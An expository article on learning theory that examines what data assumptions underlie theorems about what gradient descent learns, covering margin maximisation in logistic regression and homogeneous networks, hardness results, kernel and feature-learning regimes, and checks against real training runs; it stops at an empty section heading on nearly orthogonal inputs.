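# Data assumptions behind theorems on what gradient-based training learns

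## What a theorem about a trained network claims about real data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, and training sets them. Part of machine learning theory tries to derive mathematically which weights, or which function, training will produce. Almost every theorem of this kind holds only for certain kinds of data, such as inputs that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or two classes that a flat boundary can separate. Photographs and sentences may not meet these conditions. Anyone who wants to apply a theorem to a network trained on them needs to know what the theorem assumes about the data, and what happens to the conclusion when the assumption is only roughly true.

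Training nearly always means some form of gradient descent. The programmer chooses a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the correct labels, and starts the weights $\theta$ at random values. Each step then moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of ever smaller steps and correspondingly more of them, so that a differential equation describes the path. Real training never does this, but Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a survey of the area, notes that many results concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse.

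The learned solution is the function or the weights that training ends at, or approaches in the limit. A characterisation is a mathematical statement that identifies the learned solution without anyone running the training. It is not obvious that one should exist, because networks often have far more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and most of those do badly on new data. Gradient descent tends to reach some of the settings that fit rather than others, and a characterisation has to specify which ones.

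*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a deep learning system as architecture, data, task and learning rule. A researcher can specify all of these fully except the data, because the dataset is a sample from a distribution nobody knows. The unknown rule that produces the inputs and labels is the data-generating process. A data model is a fully specified process that a theorem uses in its place, such as "draw each input from a Gaussian and label it by the sign of its first coordinate".

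### Six points in the plane

The smallest useful example is logistic regression, a network with one neuron and no hidden layer. It gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ and predicts class $+1$ or $-1$ by the sign of the score. The loss is $\sum_n \log(1 + e^{-y_n\, w \cdot x_n})$, where $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the input and label of example $n$.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its theorem about this model with a dataset whose nearest points to the boundary are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in the positive class and their mirror images through the origin in the negative class. The example here keeps only those four points and adds a far positive point at (4, 3) and its mirror image. A point and its mirror image put the same condition on $w$, so we can follow just the three positive points, and when one moves, its mirror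 image moves too.

These data are linearly separable, meaning that some straight line puts every point on its correct side. The loss then has no minimum. Once $w$ classifies everything correctly, lengthening it always lowers the loss a bit more, so $w$ grows for ever, and the only thing left to ask is which way it points. Soudry and colleagues proved that

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\, w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

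where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat w$ points in the direction of largest margin. The margin is how far the worst-placed training example lies on the correct side of the boundary, after normalising the weights.

The margin comes from the exponential, although the loss has no explicit margin term. The pull that a correctly classified point exerts on $w$ is roughly $e^{-y_n\, w \cdot x_n}$ multiplied by the point's position. In the six-point set, the limiting direction is (1, 1), and the near points lie at distance 1.41 from the boundary while the far one lies at 4.95. When $w$ points in this direction and has length 1, the exponential weight on the far point is about 3 per cent of that on a near point. At length 5, the ratio is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Since $w$ keeps growing, the near points alone end up determining its direction.

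Moving the near point (1.5, 0.5) up half a unit, to (1.5, 1), turns the limiting direction by about 18 degrees, to (1, 2). If that point stays where it was and the far point moves from (4, 3) to (8, −1), a distance of more than five units, the limit does not change. It stays the same as long as the far point's coordinates sum to at least 2. Whether a point is "near" depends on where all the others are. If the far point moves to (2, −0.5), its coordinates sum to only 1.5, the direction turns to (4, 3), and the point at (1.5, 0.5), which used to be one of the nearest, no longer affects the limit.

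This holds in the limit but not at the start of training. At $w = 0$ every point has the same weight, so the first step is along the sum of the points, and the far point dominates that sum because it is the longest vector. Moving the far point from (4, 3) to (8, −1) turns the first step by 34 degrees.

### Kernels, features and covariance

Logistic regression has no hidden layers. Networks with hidden layers can train in two quite different ways, and a theorem usually covers one of them.

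In the kernel regime, the network's internal features barely change during training. If a network is very wide and its initial weights follow the conventional scaling, each weight changes negligibly, but together these changes have a large effect on the output. The network is then close to linear in its weights, and training on squared error amounts to kernel regression with the fixed kernel $K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta_0$ its starting weights. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts a new label from the training labels using those scores. The mathematics is tractable because the training inputs enter only through a table of similarities that stays fixed throughout training.

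In the other case, feature learning, the network's internal features adapt to the data. An experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, switches between the two cases by changing only a constant that multiplies the network's output. A network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three, on two-dimensional inputs. When the constant is 0.1, the hidden weights grow and gather around the three directions in the target network. When it is 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls. Kernel theory cannot describe the first run, and it often overestimates how many examples a feature-learning network needs.

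The covariance of a dataset is the matrix of average products of pairs of centred input coordinates. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each principal direction. Many theorems depend on the inputs only through their covariance, and some require it to take a particular form. A classic analysis of deep linear networks (networks without the nonlinear steps) by Saxe and colleagues assumes whitened inputs, whose covariance is the identity matrix, so the inputs vary equally in every direction. Other results don't require a particular covariance. For example, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) recounts that kernel regression learns fastest the functions that line up with the directions of largest variance.

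The six points show that margin and covariance are different facts about the same data.

| Positive points (each with a mirror image in the negative class) | Limiting direction | Margin | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5), (4, 3) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 9.6 |
| (0.5, 1.5), **(1.5, 1)**, (4, 3) | (1, 2) | 1.57 | 10.0 |
| (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5), **(8, −1)** | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 22.4 |
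| (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5), **(2, −0.5)** | (4, 3) | 1.30 | 2.2 |

The half-unit shift turns the classifier by 18 degrees but barely changes the covariance. Moving the far point a long way more than doubles the largest variance and leaves the classifier where it was. Someone may therefore measure a dataset's covariance very carefully and still know almost nothing about what a margin theorem predicts for it.

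### A theory of data or a theory of learning

Researchers do not yet know which facts about natural data a theory would need. Simon and colleagues (April 2026) list this question second among their ten open directions. They ask which minimal statistics of the data provide a network's learning signal, whether these differ between networks or between stages of training, and whether a model with a few fitted parameters could describe the relevant structure of a dataset. They also argue that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of deep learning, in response to the objection that it needs only the first. The theory of data would describe the structure in the data, and the theory of deep learning would explain how a network learns it.

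Two of the coauthors, Daniel Kunin and Jamie Simon, spoke more openly in Imbue's interview *learning mechanics*. Kunin said that theorists sometimes treat data as just input-output pairs, choose problems that suit their favourite tools, and consider the data last. Simon described the idea that the complexity is in the data rather than the model. This suggests that a theorist should study the simplest model that still learns features and ask what it does with arbitrary data.

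According to *thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay on the paper, some people in machine learning argue for putting data first. Their reasoning is that deep learning works reasonably well across many architectures and learning algorithms, so the secret must lie in what these share, the data. According to the essay, no existing theory of data is satisfying, and the closest is the work on single-index models, in which the label depends on the input through only one direction.

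A sharper version appeared in the comments under *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical online review of Simon and colleagues. One commenter argued that the theory of learning is now sophisticated but still connects badly with the leading language models, and that this is evidence that the missing complexity is in the data. The commenter also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, these show that no learning method does well on completely arbitrary data, so success has to reflect structure in the data. The reviewer replied that the same theorems also imply that generalisation must reflect the bias of the learner, since a rock does not generalise from any dataset. They also asked why, if one kind of theory has failed in practice, we should expect the other kind to succeed.

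The reviewer seems right about the logic. Even with six points, the data alone do not determine what training learns. Soudry and colleagues stretched one coordinate of their dataset twentyfold and trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. After two million passes through the data, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction, whereas ordinary gradient descent behaved as the theorem predicts. The learning rule therefore determines which facts about the data matter. Still, the commenter has a point that the missing knowledge is about the data, since the rule for gradient descent fits on one line and nobody can describe photographs that way.

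Data assumptions also matter to safety researchers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most current methods for making AI systems behave as intended work by shaping the training data, so their success depends on how data shape the trained network. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks researchers to develop models of training and "critically examine their theoretical assumptions", in the hope of steering training instead of only evaluating the finished model.

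### From the theorem to a network

A theorem supports conclusions about a network trained on real data only if four conditions hold. The division into four is just a way to organise the discussion.

The data link is the claim that the real dataset has the property the theorem assumes. For logistic regression the property is separability, which means that some linear classifier gets every training example right. This is easy to test, and it almost always holds when there are more input coordinates than examples. The link is much harder to establish when the conclusion is about new data. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) derives a bound on test error from the same logistic-regression limit, but to do so it assumes that each class is distributed around its own centre with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Unlike separability,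 which is a property of a fixed training set, this assumption is about the process that generates the data, and nobody has written down that process for photographs of cats, for example.

The theorem link is the claim that training on data with the property gives the stated solution. A proof establishes this claim, but only under the exact conditions of the theorem. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers every separable dataset, every starting point and every small enough step size, for losses that fall off exponentially. It does not quite cover the usual classifier with an intercept, $w \cdot x + b$. Appending a constant coordinate to each input brings the intercept within the theorem, but the limit then minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, whereas the standard maximum-margin classifier minimises only $\|w\|^2$.

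The next link, approximation, is the claim that the conclusion still holds when the property is only roughly true and people train as they do in practice. The six-point example gives less support here. Adding one mislabelled example, a positive point at (−1, −1), means no line separates the classes. The loss then has a minimum at a finite $w$, and every point, including the far ones, affects where it is. Even when the property holds exactly, convergence is slow, because the gap to the limiting direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$. On the dataset with the near point at (1.5, 1), starting from zero weights with a step size of 0.1, the direction is still about nine degrees from its limit after a thousand steps and about six degrees after a million.

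How much this matters depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Vardi reports a result by Shamir that a classifier far from the limit can already have a large margin on most of the training set, which is enough for it to do well on new data. He also describes a simple family of linear networks in which, if the initial weights are large enough, stopping at a loss of $10^{-10}$, when most practitioners would consider training finished, leads to a different kind of solution than training forever.

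The prediction check, finally, compares the predicted solution with a network actually trained on the data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the norm of its last layer rose roughly logarithmically, from 13.6 to 27.5. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the error on them fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The theory predicts this combination, because growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. But these numbers concern the length of the weights, and the theorem is about their direction. *Position* (2026) proposes a more direct measurement, which is to track the normalised margin in the last hidden layer and the angle between the classifier and the maximum-margin solution after training error reaches zero.

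A check must also be able to rule out a rival account. On the four near points alone, the maximum-margin direction and the direction between the two class averages are both (1, 1), so a network that learns this direction doesn't favor either account. Moving the near point to (1.5, 1) makes the two directions differ by 12 degrees.

Proving a theorem, checking whether a dataset meets its assumptions, and testing whether a trained network reaches the predicted solution can each be done independently. A statistician can test a dataset for separability without training a network on it, and a mathematician can prove the theorem without any data. An experimenter may find the predicted solution in a network that violates half the assumptions, which would be interesting but unexplained.

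For logistic regression, a reader can check on a laptop whether the margin theorem applies to real data. The first step is to fit the model and see whether the training error reaches zero. If it never does, the data do not meet the theorem's assumption and the theorem does not apply. If it does, the reader can compute the maximum-margin direction separately and plot the model's angle to it against the logarithm of the number of steps. The reader can then delete the examples furthest from the boundary and train again. The directions from the two runs will differ at first, as they did after the first step in the six-point example, but the angle between them should slowly shrink. If it settles at a fixed nonzero value instead, the theorem does not cover something in the loss, the optimiser or the regularisation.

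## Listing what a theorem assumes about its data

The margin theorem for logistic regression assumes only one thing of its data, which is that a flat boundary separates the classes in the training set. Theorems about networks with hidden layers usually assume far more, because finding good weights for such a network can be computationally very hard, and whether it is hard depends on the data.

### The same network on two kinds of input

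Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied a network simple enough to show both cases. It cuts the input $x$ into $k$ patches that do not overlap, applies the same weight vector $w$ (a filter) to each patch, replaces negative results by zero, and averages:

$$f(x;w) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(w \cdot x[i]), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(0, z).$$

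The function $\sigma$ is the ReLU, a common nonlinear function. A network of the same form with filter $w^*$ generates the labels without noise, so $w^*$ fits them perfectly.

If the inputs can be anything, this problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof turns a puzzle into a training set. Given a list of elements and some groups of them, the puzzle is to divide the elements into $k$ teams so that no group falls entirely inside one team. Brutzkus and Globerson create one training input per element, with label $1/k$, and one per group, with label 0. The filter has $k$ blocks of weights, and the elements with clearly positive weight in a block form a team. An element's output can reach $1/k$ only if some block gives it positive weight. A group's output can be 0 only if no block gives the group a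 positive total, so no team contains a whole group. A filter with small enough error therefore provides a solution to the puzzle.

Now let every input coordinate be an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. For vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u\cdot x)\,\sigma(v\cdot x)\big] = \frac{\|u\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

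and the average loss depends only on the lengths of $w$ and $w^*$ and the angle between them. Each small enough step of gradient descent then shrinks $w$ or stretches it and adds a nonnegative multiple of $w^*$, so the angle to $w^*$ keeps falling. Training could stall only at zero, which is a local maximum, or at one point exactly opposite $w^*$, and a random start almost never lies exactly opposite. Gradient descent therefore gets within error $\epsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$.

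Brutzkus and Globerson also tested both cases with the same target filter. The hard case used 800 training examples built from a puzzle with 40 elements and 760 groups of 20, and the easy case used 800 Gaussian inputs. They trained with AdaGrad, which adapts step sizes much as Adam does. It recovered the target filter on the Gaussian inputs, but on the puzzle inputs it got stuck at a loss of 0.06, where a filter of all zeros achieves about 0.1. Because only the inputs differed, this shows that some restriction on them is necessary. It does not show that they have to be Gaussian, and Brutzkus and Globerson suggest other distributions that might work.

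The theorem also requires that the patches not overlap. If they do, they share parts of the input, and terms that were constant for independent patches depend on the direction of $w$. For a filter of length two that moves one position at a time, Brutzkus and Globerson found a target for which gradient descent gets stuck with probability at least 1/4, even on Gaussian inputs. Across more than 1,200 sampled targets, however, at least one in 17 random starts reached the best filter, so in practice a few dozen restarts would usually be enough.

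### Inputs and targets

That theorem assumes both that the inputs are Gaussian and that a network of the same form produces the labels. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, gave evidence that a good assumption about either the inputs or the labels does not remove the need for an assumption about the other.

Suppose the inputs are as well behaved as one could wish, standard Gaussian, and the target is the wave $\cos(2\pi\, w^* \cdot x)$. The learner even knows this form and only has to find $w^*$. The average squared loss of a guess $w$ works out to

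$$1 + \tfrac12 e^{-8\pi^2\|w\|^2} + \tfrac12 e^{-8\pi^2\|w^*\|^2} - e^{-2\pi^2\|w-w^*\|^2} - e^{-2\pi^2\|w+w^*\|^2}.$$

Only the last two terms contain information about where $w^*$ is, and they shrink extremely quickly with distance from it. For $w^* = (2, 2)$, the part of the gradient that points towards $w^*$ has size about $10^{-7}$ at distance one and about $4 \times 10^{-33}$ at distance two. The loss is so flat almost everywhere that the computer's rounding errors exceed its slope, although it has no false minima that could trap gradient descent.

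Shamir proved a much more general version. The target can be any periodic function of $w^* \cdot x$, the inputs can come from any mixture of sufficiently smooth distributions, and the network can have any architecture. The target's frequencies lie close to multiples of $w^*$, because smooth inputs blur them only slightly. If $w^*$ points in a random direction in high dimensions, any fixed function, including the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights, has almost no overlap with the target. The gradient is therefore nearly the same whatever $w^*$ is. For Gaussian mixtures, its variance over random directions of $w^*$ is at most of order $e^{-c\min(d,\,r^2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, $\|w^*\| = 2r$ and $c$ is a constant. When $r$ is small, the target oscillates slowly and this bound is no obstacle to learning.

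In the other half of the paper, Shamir fixes the target, a sum of ReLU units clipped to lie between 0 and 1, and lets the inputs vary. Any such result has to restrict the algorithm, because an algorithm could have the target built in. Shamir considers algorithms whose predictions stay the same when someone stretches or shears all the inputs. Such an algorithm can't distinguish the fixed target on stretched inputs from a different target on the original inputs. If it could learn the fixed target for every input distribution, it could learn every target of the same type, which would contradict a standard conjecture about hard learning problems. Plain gradient descent belongs to this class only if the programmer first whitens the inputs, because its predictions stay the same under rotations but not under stretches. This half therefore covers less of actual practice than the half about waves.

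At first sight, Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Eigenvalue Decay Implies Polynomial-Time Learnability for Neural Networks*, proved the opposite. They assume something about the inputs alone and allow arbitrary labels. Their assumption concerns the Gram matrix, the table of kernel similarities $k(x_i, x_j)$ between all pairs of $m$ training inputs, divided by $m$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ must fall quickly, for instance like $i^{-p}$. The learner then does nearly as well as the best network in a given class, after seeing a number of examples of order

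$$m \approx \frac{B^{1/p}}{\epsilon^{2+3/p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted excess error, and $B$ measures how large a kernel predictor has to be to imitate the networks in the class. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to $B$ itself, which can be exponentially large. If $B$ is $10^{30}$ and $p$ is 10, the factor drops from $10^{30}$ to 1,000.

Goel and Klivans note that people have observed eigenvalue decay in common datasets, whereas real inputs are rarely Gaussian. But the theorem needs very steep decay. For $\ell$ ReLU units that feed one output unit and an error of $\epsilon$, the $i$-th eigenvalue must fall like $i^{-\ell/\epsilon}$. Taken at face value, ten units and an error of 0.1 give an exponent of 100, so doubling $i$ divides the eigenvalue by about $10^{30}$. Double-precision arithmetic has only about 16 digits, so it could not confirm such steep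 decay. With smooth S-shaped units instead of ReLUs, the exponent is about 11 and doubling $i$ divides the eigenvalue by about 1,900, which is steep but measurable.

This steepness is also why the theorem doesn't contradict Shamir's. A target that oscillates quickly needs many ReLU units, and each extra unit makes the required decay steeper. Shamir's bound weakens when Gaussian inputs barely vary in some directions. Goel and Klivans's learner is a form of kernel regression. Their theorem shows that an efficient algorithm can learn what such a network computes, but it doesn't show what gradient descent on the network itself would learn.

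### What holds for any dataset

Some theorems make no assumption about a distribution. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe two of their main results as fully deterministic. These results hold for any training set and for networks whose features change during training.

Stack the network's outputs on all training examples into one vector, and let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights. Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rate $-J_S^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. If a pattern of errors $h$ across the training examples always satisfies $J_S^\top h = 0$ as it evolves forward in time, it never moves a weight and so cannot change the prediction on any input. Litman and Guo call the space of such patterns the reservoir, and label noise in the reservoir does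 no harm on new data.

This is true, but if the kernel $J_S J_S^\top$ is invertible, as it is in the standard proofs that very wide networks reach zero training loss, every error pattern moves some weight and the reservoir is empty. The claim then concerns only patterns that move the weights a little. Litman and Guo also bound the effect of these patterns on predictions, but the bound contains a factor that depends on the test points.

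Litman and Guo's other deterministic result is that, under squared loss, the change in the test outputs over any stretch of training equals a matrix $A$ times the change in the training outputs, however much the kernel drifts. They checked this on a run in which the kernel moved by up to 4.8 times its initial size. The predicted and actual test changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. The identity is exact for gradient flow, so the error presumably comes from finite steps or from the numerical approximation of the matrices.

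But computing $A$ requires the network's responses at the test points throughout training. Someone who has these has already run the training and could look at the test outputs, so the result is not a characterisation.

Litman and Guo prove that a theorem based only on the training run cannot determine how a network's output changes at a test input. They add to any network's output a term $\psi(z)\,\phi(w)$, where $z$ is the input and $w$ the weights. The function $\psi$ is a smooth bump that is zero at every training input but not at some chosen test input, and $\phi$ changes between the start and end of training. On the training set, the original and modified networks have the same outputs and the same gradients with respect to their weights, so their weights follow exactly the same path. At the test input, their outputs change by different amounts.

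To close the gap, Litman and Guo assume that the inputs lie on a smooth surface of low dimension $d_{\mathcal M}$ and that the network varies smoothly along it. The error then depends on the largest distance from any point on the surface to the nearest training example. With $n$ examples, this distance shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/d_{\mathcal M}}$. Halving it takes about four times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and about a million times as many on a twenty-dimensional one. They acknowledge that their error bound is most informative for low-dimensional data.

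Work on neural collapse removes the inputs in a different way. When people keep training an image classifier after it has fitted every example, the last-layer features of each class tend to gather at one point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. The unconstrained-features account explains this by treating the features as free variables, as if the earlier layers could place each example wherever they liked. In its squared-loss version one minimises

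$$\frac{1}{2n}\|WH - Y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2,$$

where each column of $H$ holds the features of one example, $W$ is the last layer, $Y$ has a 1 for the correct class of each example and 0 elsewhere, and the last two terms penalise large weights and features. The inputs do not appear anywhere.

With at least as many features as classes, this problem has an explicit solution. All examples of a class share one feature vector, and the vectors of different classes are at right angles. An example from a class with $n_k$ members gets the score $\max(0,\, 1 - \tau/\sqrt{n_k})$ for its own class and 0 for the others, where $\tau = n\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. If all classes are the same size, their vectors have equal length, and subtracting the overall mean leaves the corners of a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle for three classes), which is the pattern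 seen in trained networks. If the sizes differ, the symmetry breaks. With $\tau = 4$, a class of 100 examples gets the score 0.6, a class of 25 gets 0.2, and a class of 16 gets 0, so its feature vector is zero. The simplex result therefore assumes balanced classes, which is easy to miss in a proof but can be checked by counting the examples in each class.

The free features matter more for what the account can explain. Shuffling the labels leaves the class sizes as they were, so the solution looks the same for meaningless labels as for correct ones. The data come back if the features have to be computed from the inputs. In the simplest case $H = VX$, where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs and $V$ is a layer of weights, and the penalty applies to $V$ instead of $H$. If the inputs are linearly independent, the smallest $V$ that yields given features costs

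$$\|V\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(H (X^\top X)^{-1} H^\top\big).$$

This equals $\|H\|^2$ for every $H$ only when the training inputs have length one and are at right angles to each other. Otherwise the similarities between inputs matter, and the quantity becomes large when two nearly identical photographs have very different features. So for a linear layer, making "no assumption about the inputs" has the same effect as assuming they are orthonormal, which is a rather strong assumption.

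### Making the list

The list can begin with the inputs' distribution, their covariance and any limit on their length, followed by the target (the rule that produces the labels) and the label noise. Some theorems instead put their conditions on the particular training set, such as separability or nearly orthogonal examples. Many also require a certain ratio of examples to input coordinates. Shamir's results are a good reason to be suspicious when the entry for the inputs or the target is empty. The theorem either makes up for the missing assumption with another, as Goel and Klivans do with their very steep decay, or draws a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

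For the convolutional network, the theorem assumes that the inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the target is a network of the same form, and the labels have no noise. It sets no condition on the training set or the ratio of examples to coordinates, because Brutzkus and Globerson analyse the average loss over the whole distribution, which in effect assumes infinite data. Their run with 800 examples suggests that this assumption is harmless here, but they leave the proof for finite samples to future work.

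Hidden assumptions about the data often show up in the notation. An expectation in place of an average over $n$ examples means infinite data. If the proof draws a new example at every step, no example repeats. An identity matrix in place of the covariance means whitened inputs, and $n/K$ as the size of each of $K$ classes means balanced classes.

It helps to mark which entries can be measured. One can compute class sizes, separability, angles between examples, the covariance and the Gram eigenvalues from the dataset. Tests on the data can show that the inputs are not Gaussian, but they cannot prove that they are. With only one label per example, one cannot tell how noisy the labels are.

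Litman and Guo's assumptions are easier to list than most because the paper prints them in a table. Four of its nine entries concern the network, the loss or a quantity that the analyst chooses. One of these four requires the network's output to be twice continuously differentiable in its weights, which matters in practice because it strictly rules out ReLU networks. A fifth entry requires the network's responses at the test points to change smoothly along the training path, which one can estimate from a run but not guarantee. The remaining four involve the data. The table below lists those four, along with three conditions that appear in the theorems but not in Litman and Guo's table.

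| Assumption | In the printed table? | How far a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on a smooth low-dimensional surface, with a network smooth along it | Yes | Partly: one can estimate the dimension, but the largest gap depends on unseen inputs |
| Independent examples from one distribution | Yes | Refutable, for example by near-duplicates or drift over time |
| Each batch independent of earlier training | Yes | Fully, from the training script |
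| Replacing two examples changes certain gradients by only about $1/n$ | Yes | Not from the data alone: it needs many retrained networks |
| Gradient flow, for the deterministic results | No | Fully: real training takes finite steps |
| Bounded variance of the gradient noise | No | Estimable along one run |
| Zero average gradient, over the whole distribution, in the directions that count as noise | No | Only roughly, with a large set of fresh examples |

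The last row carries much of the argument. It belongs to a theorem about stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Litman and Guo compare directions in which the gradient averages to zero over the whole distribution, which they call noise, with directions in which it does not, which they call signal. After training for a time $T$ with batches of size $b$, the effect of a signal direction on test outputs grows like $T$, while that of a noise direction is at most of order

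$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}}.$$

The first term grows as fast with $T$ as the signal does, so longer training does not separate signal from noise by more than a factor of about $\sqrt n$. Only adding examples increases this factor. On a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which directions are signal and which are noise.

The assumption in the row about batches, that each batch is fresh, is the easiest to check, and it fails in nearly all training that makes more than one pass through the data. Litman and Guo use it to justify a modified optimiser, which updates a weight only when the direction of the update is consistent enough across the examples in a batch. They tested the optimiser on division modulo 97, training on a quarter of the problems. It reached 95 per cent accuracy on the rest after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. The training set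 had only 2,328 of the 9,312 problems, so even one example per step would have meant repeats, and the proof for fresh batches does not explain the speed-up. Litman and Guo also offer a correction for fixed datasets and bound the error that repeated batches introduce, but the bound cannot be computed because it depends on the unknown data distribution.

A reader can test whether a list of assumptions is complete by shuffling the labels of a real training set, which leaves the inputs and class sizes unchanged. If the list contains nothing about how labels relate to inputs, the theorem's conclusion must also hold for a network trained on the shuffled set, as long as the theorem's other conditions are still met. The shuffled run may take longer to fit its labels. If the predicted solution appears only with the true labels after both runs have converged, the theorem relies on a property of the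 target missing from the list. If the solution appears in both runs, the theorem may well describe training correctly, but it cannot by itself explain why the network does well on new data, since a network trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance there.

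## Classifiers that maximise the margin: the geometry of the training points

Logistic regression on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction, which anyone with the data can compute without training. A similar theorem covers a large class of deep networks with almost as few assumptions, but its conclusion is weaker. Predicting a particular function requires further assumptions about how the training points lie relative to each other.

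### The margin theorem for deep networks

A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$:

$$f(x; c\,\theta) = c^L f(x;\theta).$$

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms, the constants that each neuron adds to its input. The order is then the number of layers. The same holds for networks that use the leaky ReLU, $\phi(z) = \max(z, \gamma z)$, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero.

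Rescaling the weights of such a network never changes the sign of its output, so only the direction of $\theta$ matters for classification. Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest value of $y_i f(x_i;\theta)$ over the training set, divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. Their theorem for gradient flow assumes a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail (the logistic loss has one), and a moment in training when the loss is so low that the network must classify every example correctly. For the logistic loss averaged over $n$ examples, this threshold is $(\ln 2)/n$. From then on the loss falls to zero, the weights grow without limit, and a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, of the problem

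$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i;\theta) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

This left open whether the direction converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it converges under a regularity condition that almost all modern networks meet.

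The margin problem also depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the KKT result to steepest descent in other norms. Sign gradient descent, for example, uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. Its margin problem minimises the largest absolute weight instead of the sum of squared weights.

Convergence is slow. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a constant step size, the normalised margin was about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ in the same number of epochs, and the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$. The run with a constant step size had therefore reached at most about 15 per cent of the available margin.

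### Why the theorem does not name a function

Written out, the main KKT condition is

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

with $\lambda_i = 0$ for every example whose constraint is slack. In logistic regression the gradient is just $x_i$, the problem is convex, and there is one solution. In a ReLU network the gradient depends on which neurons are active on which examples. That in turn depends on $\theta$, so the equation can have a great many solutions.

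A small calculation shows how many. Take 100 positive examples with orthonormal inputs (length one, at right angles) and a two-layer ReLU network $\sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$ that trains both layers. Divide the examples into groups in any way, and give each group one neuron whose weights are proportional to the sum of the group's inputs. If we scale the neurons so that every example gets the output 1, the network satisfies the KKT conditions, provided the slope of the ReLU at zero counts as 0, as it does in standard software. For groups of sizes $s_1, s_2, \dots$ the cost is

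$$\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 = \sum_j \sqrt{s_j}.$$

The margin problem's objective is 10 for a single neuron covering all the examples, 14.1 for two neurons covering 50 each, and 100 for 100 separate neurons. Only the single neuron solves the margin problem, but the theorem permits all three networks. They are also different functions. At the new input $x_1 - x_2$, the single neuron outputs 0 and the 100 separate neurons together output 1.

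Deep linear networks avoid this difficulty. Ji and Telgarsky showed that when such a network has one output, each layer's weight matrix approaches rank one, so its neurons' weight vectors end up along a single line. For nonlinear networks, one can instead solve the margin problem for a fully known dataset, as researchers have done for modular addition, or look for a property of the data that leaves only one stationary point.

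### Nearly orthogonal inputs

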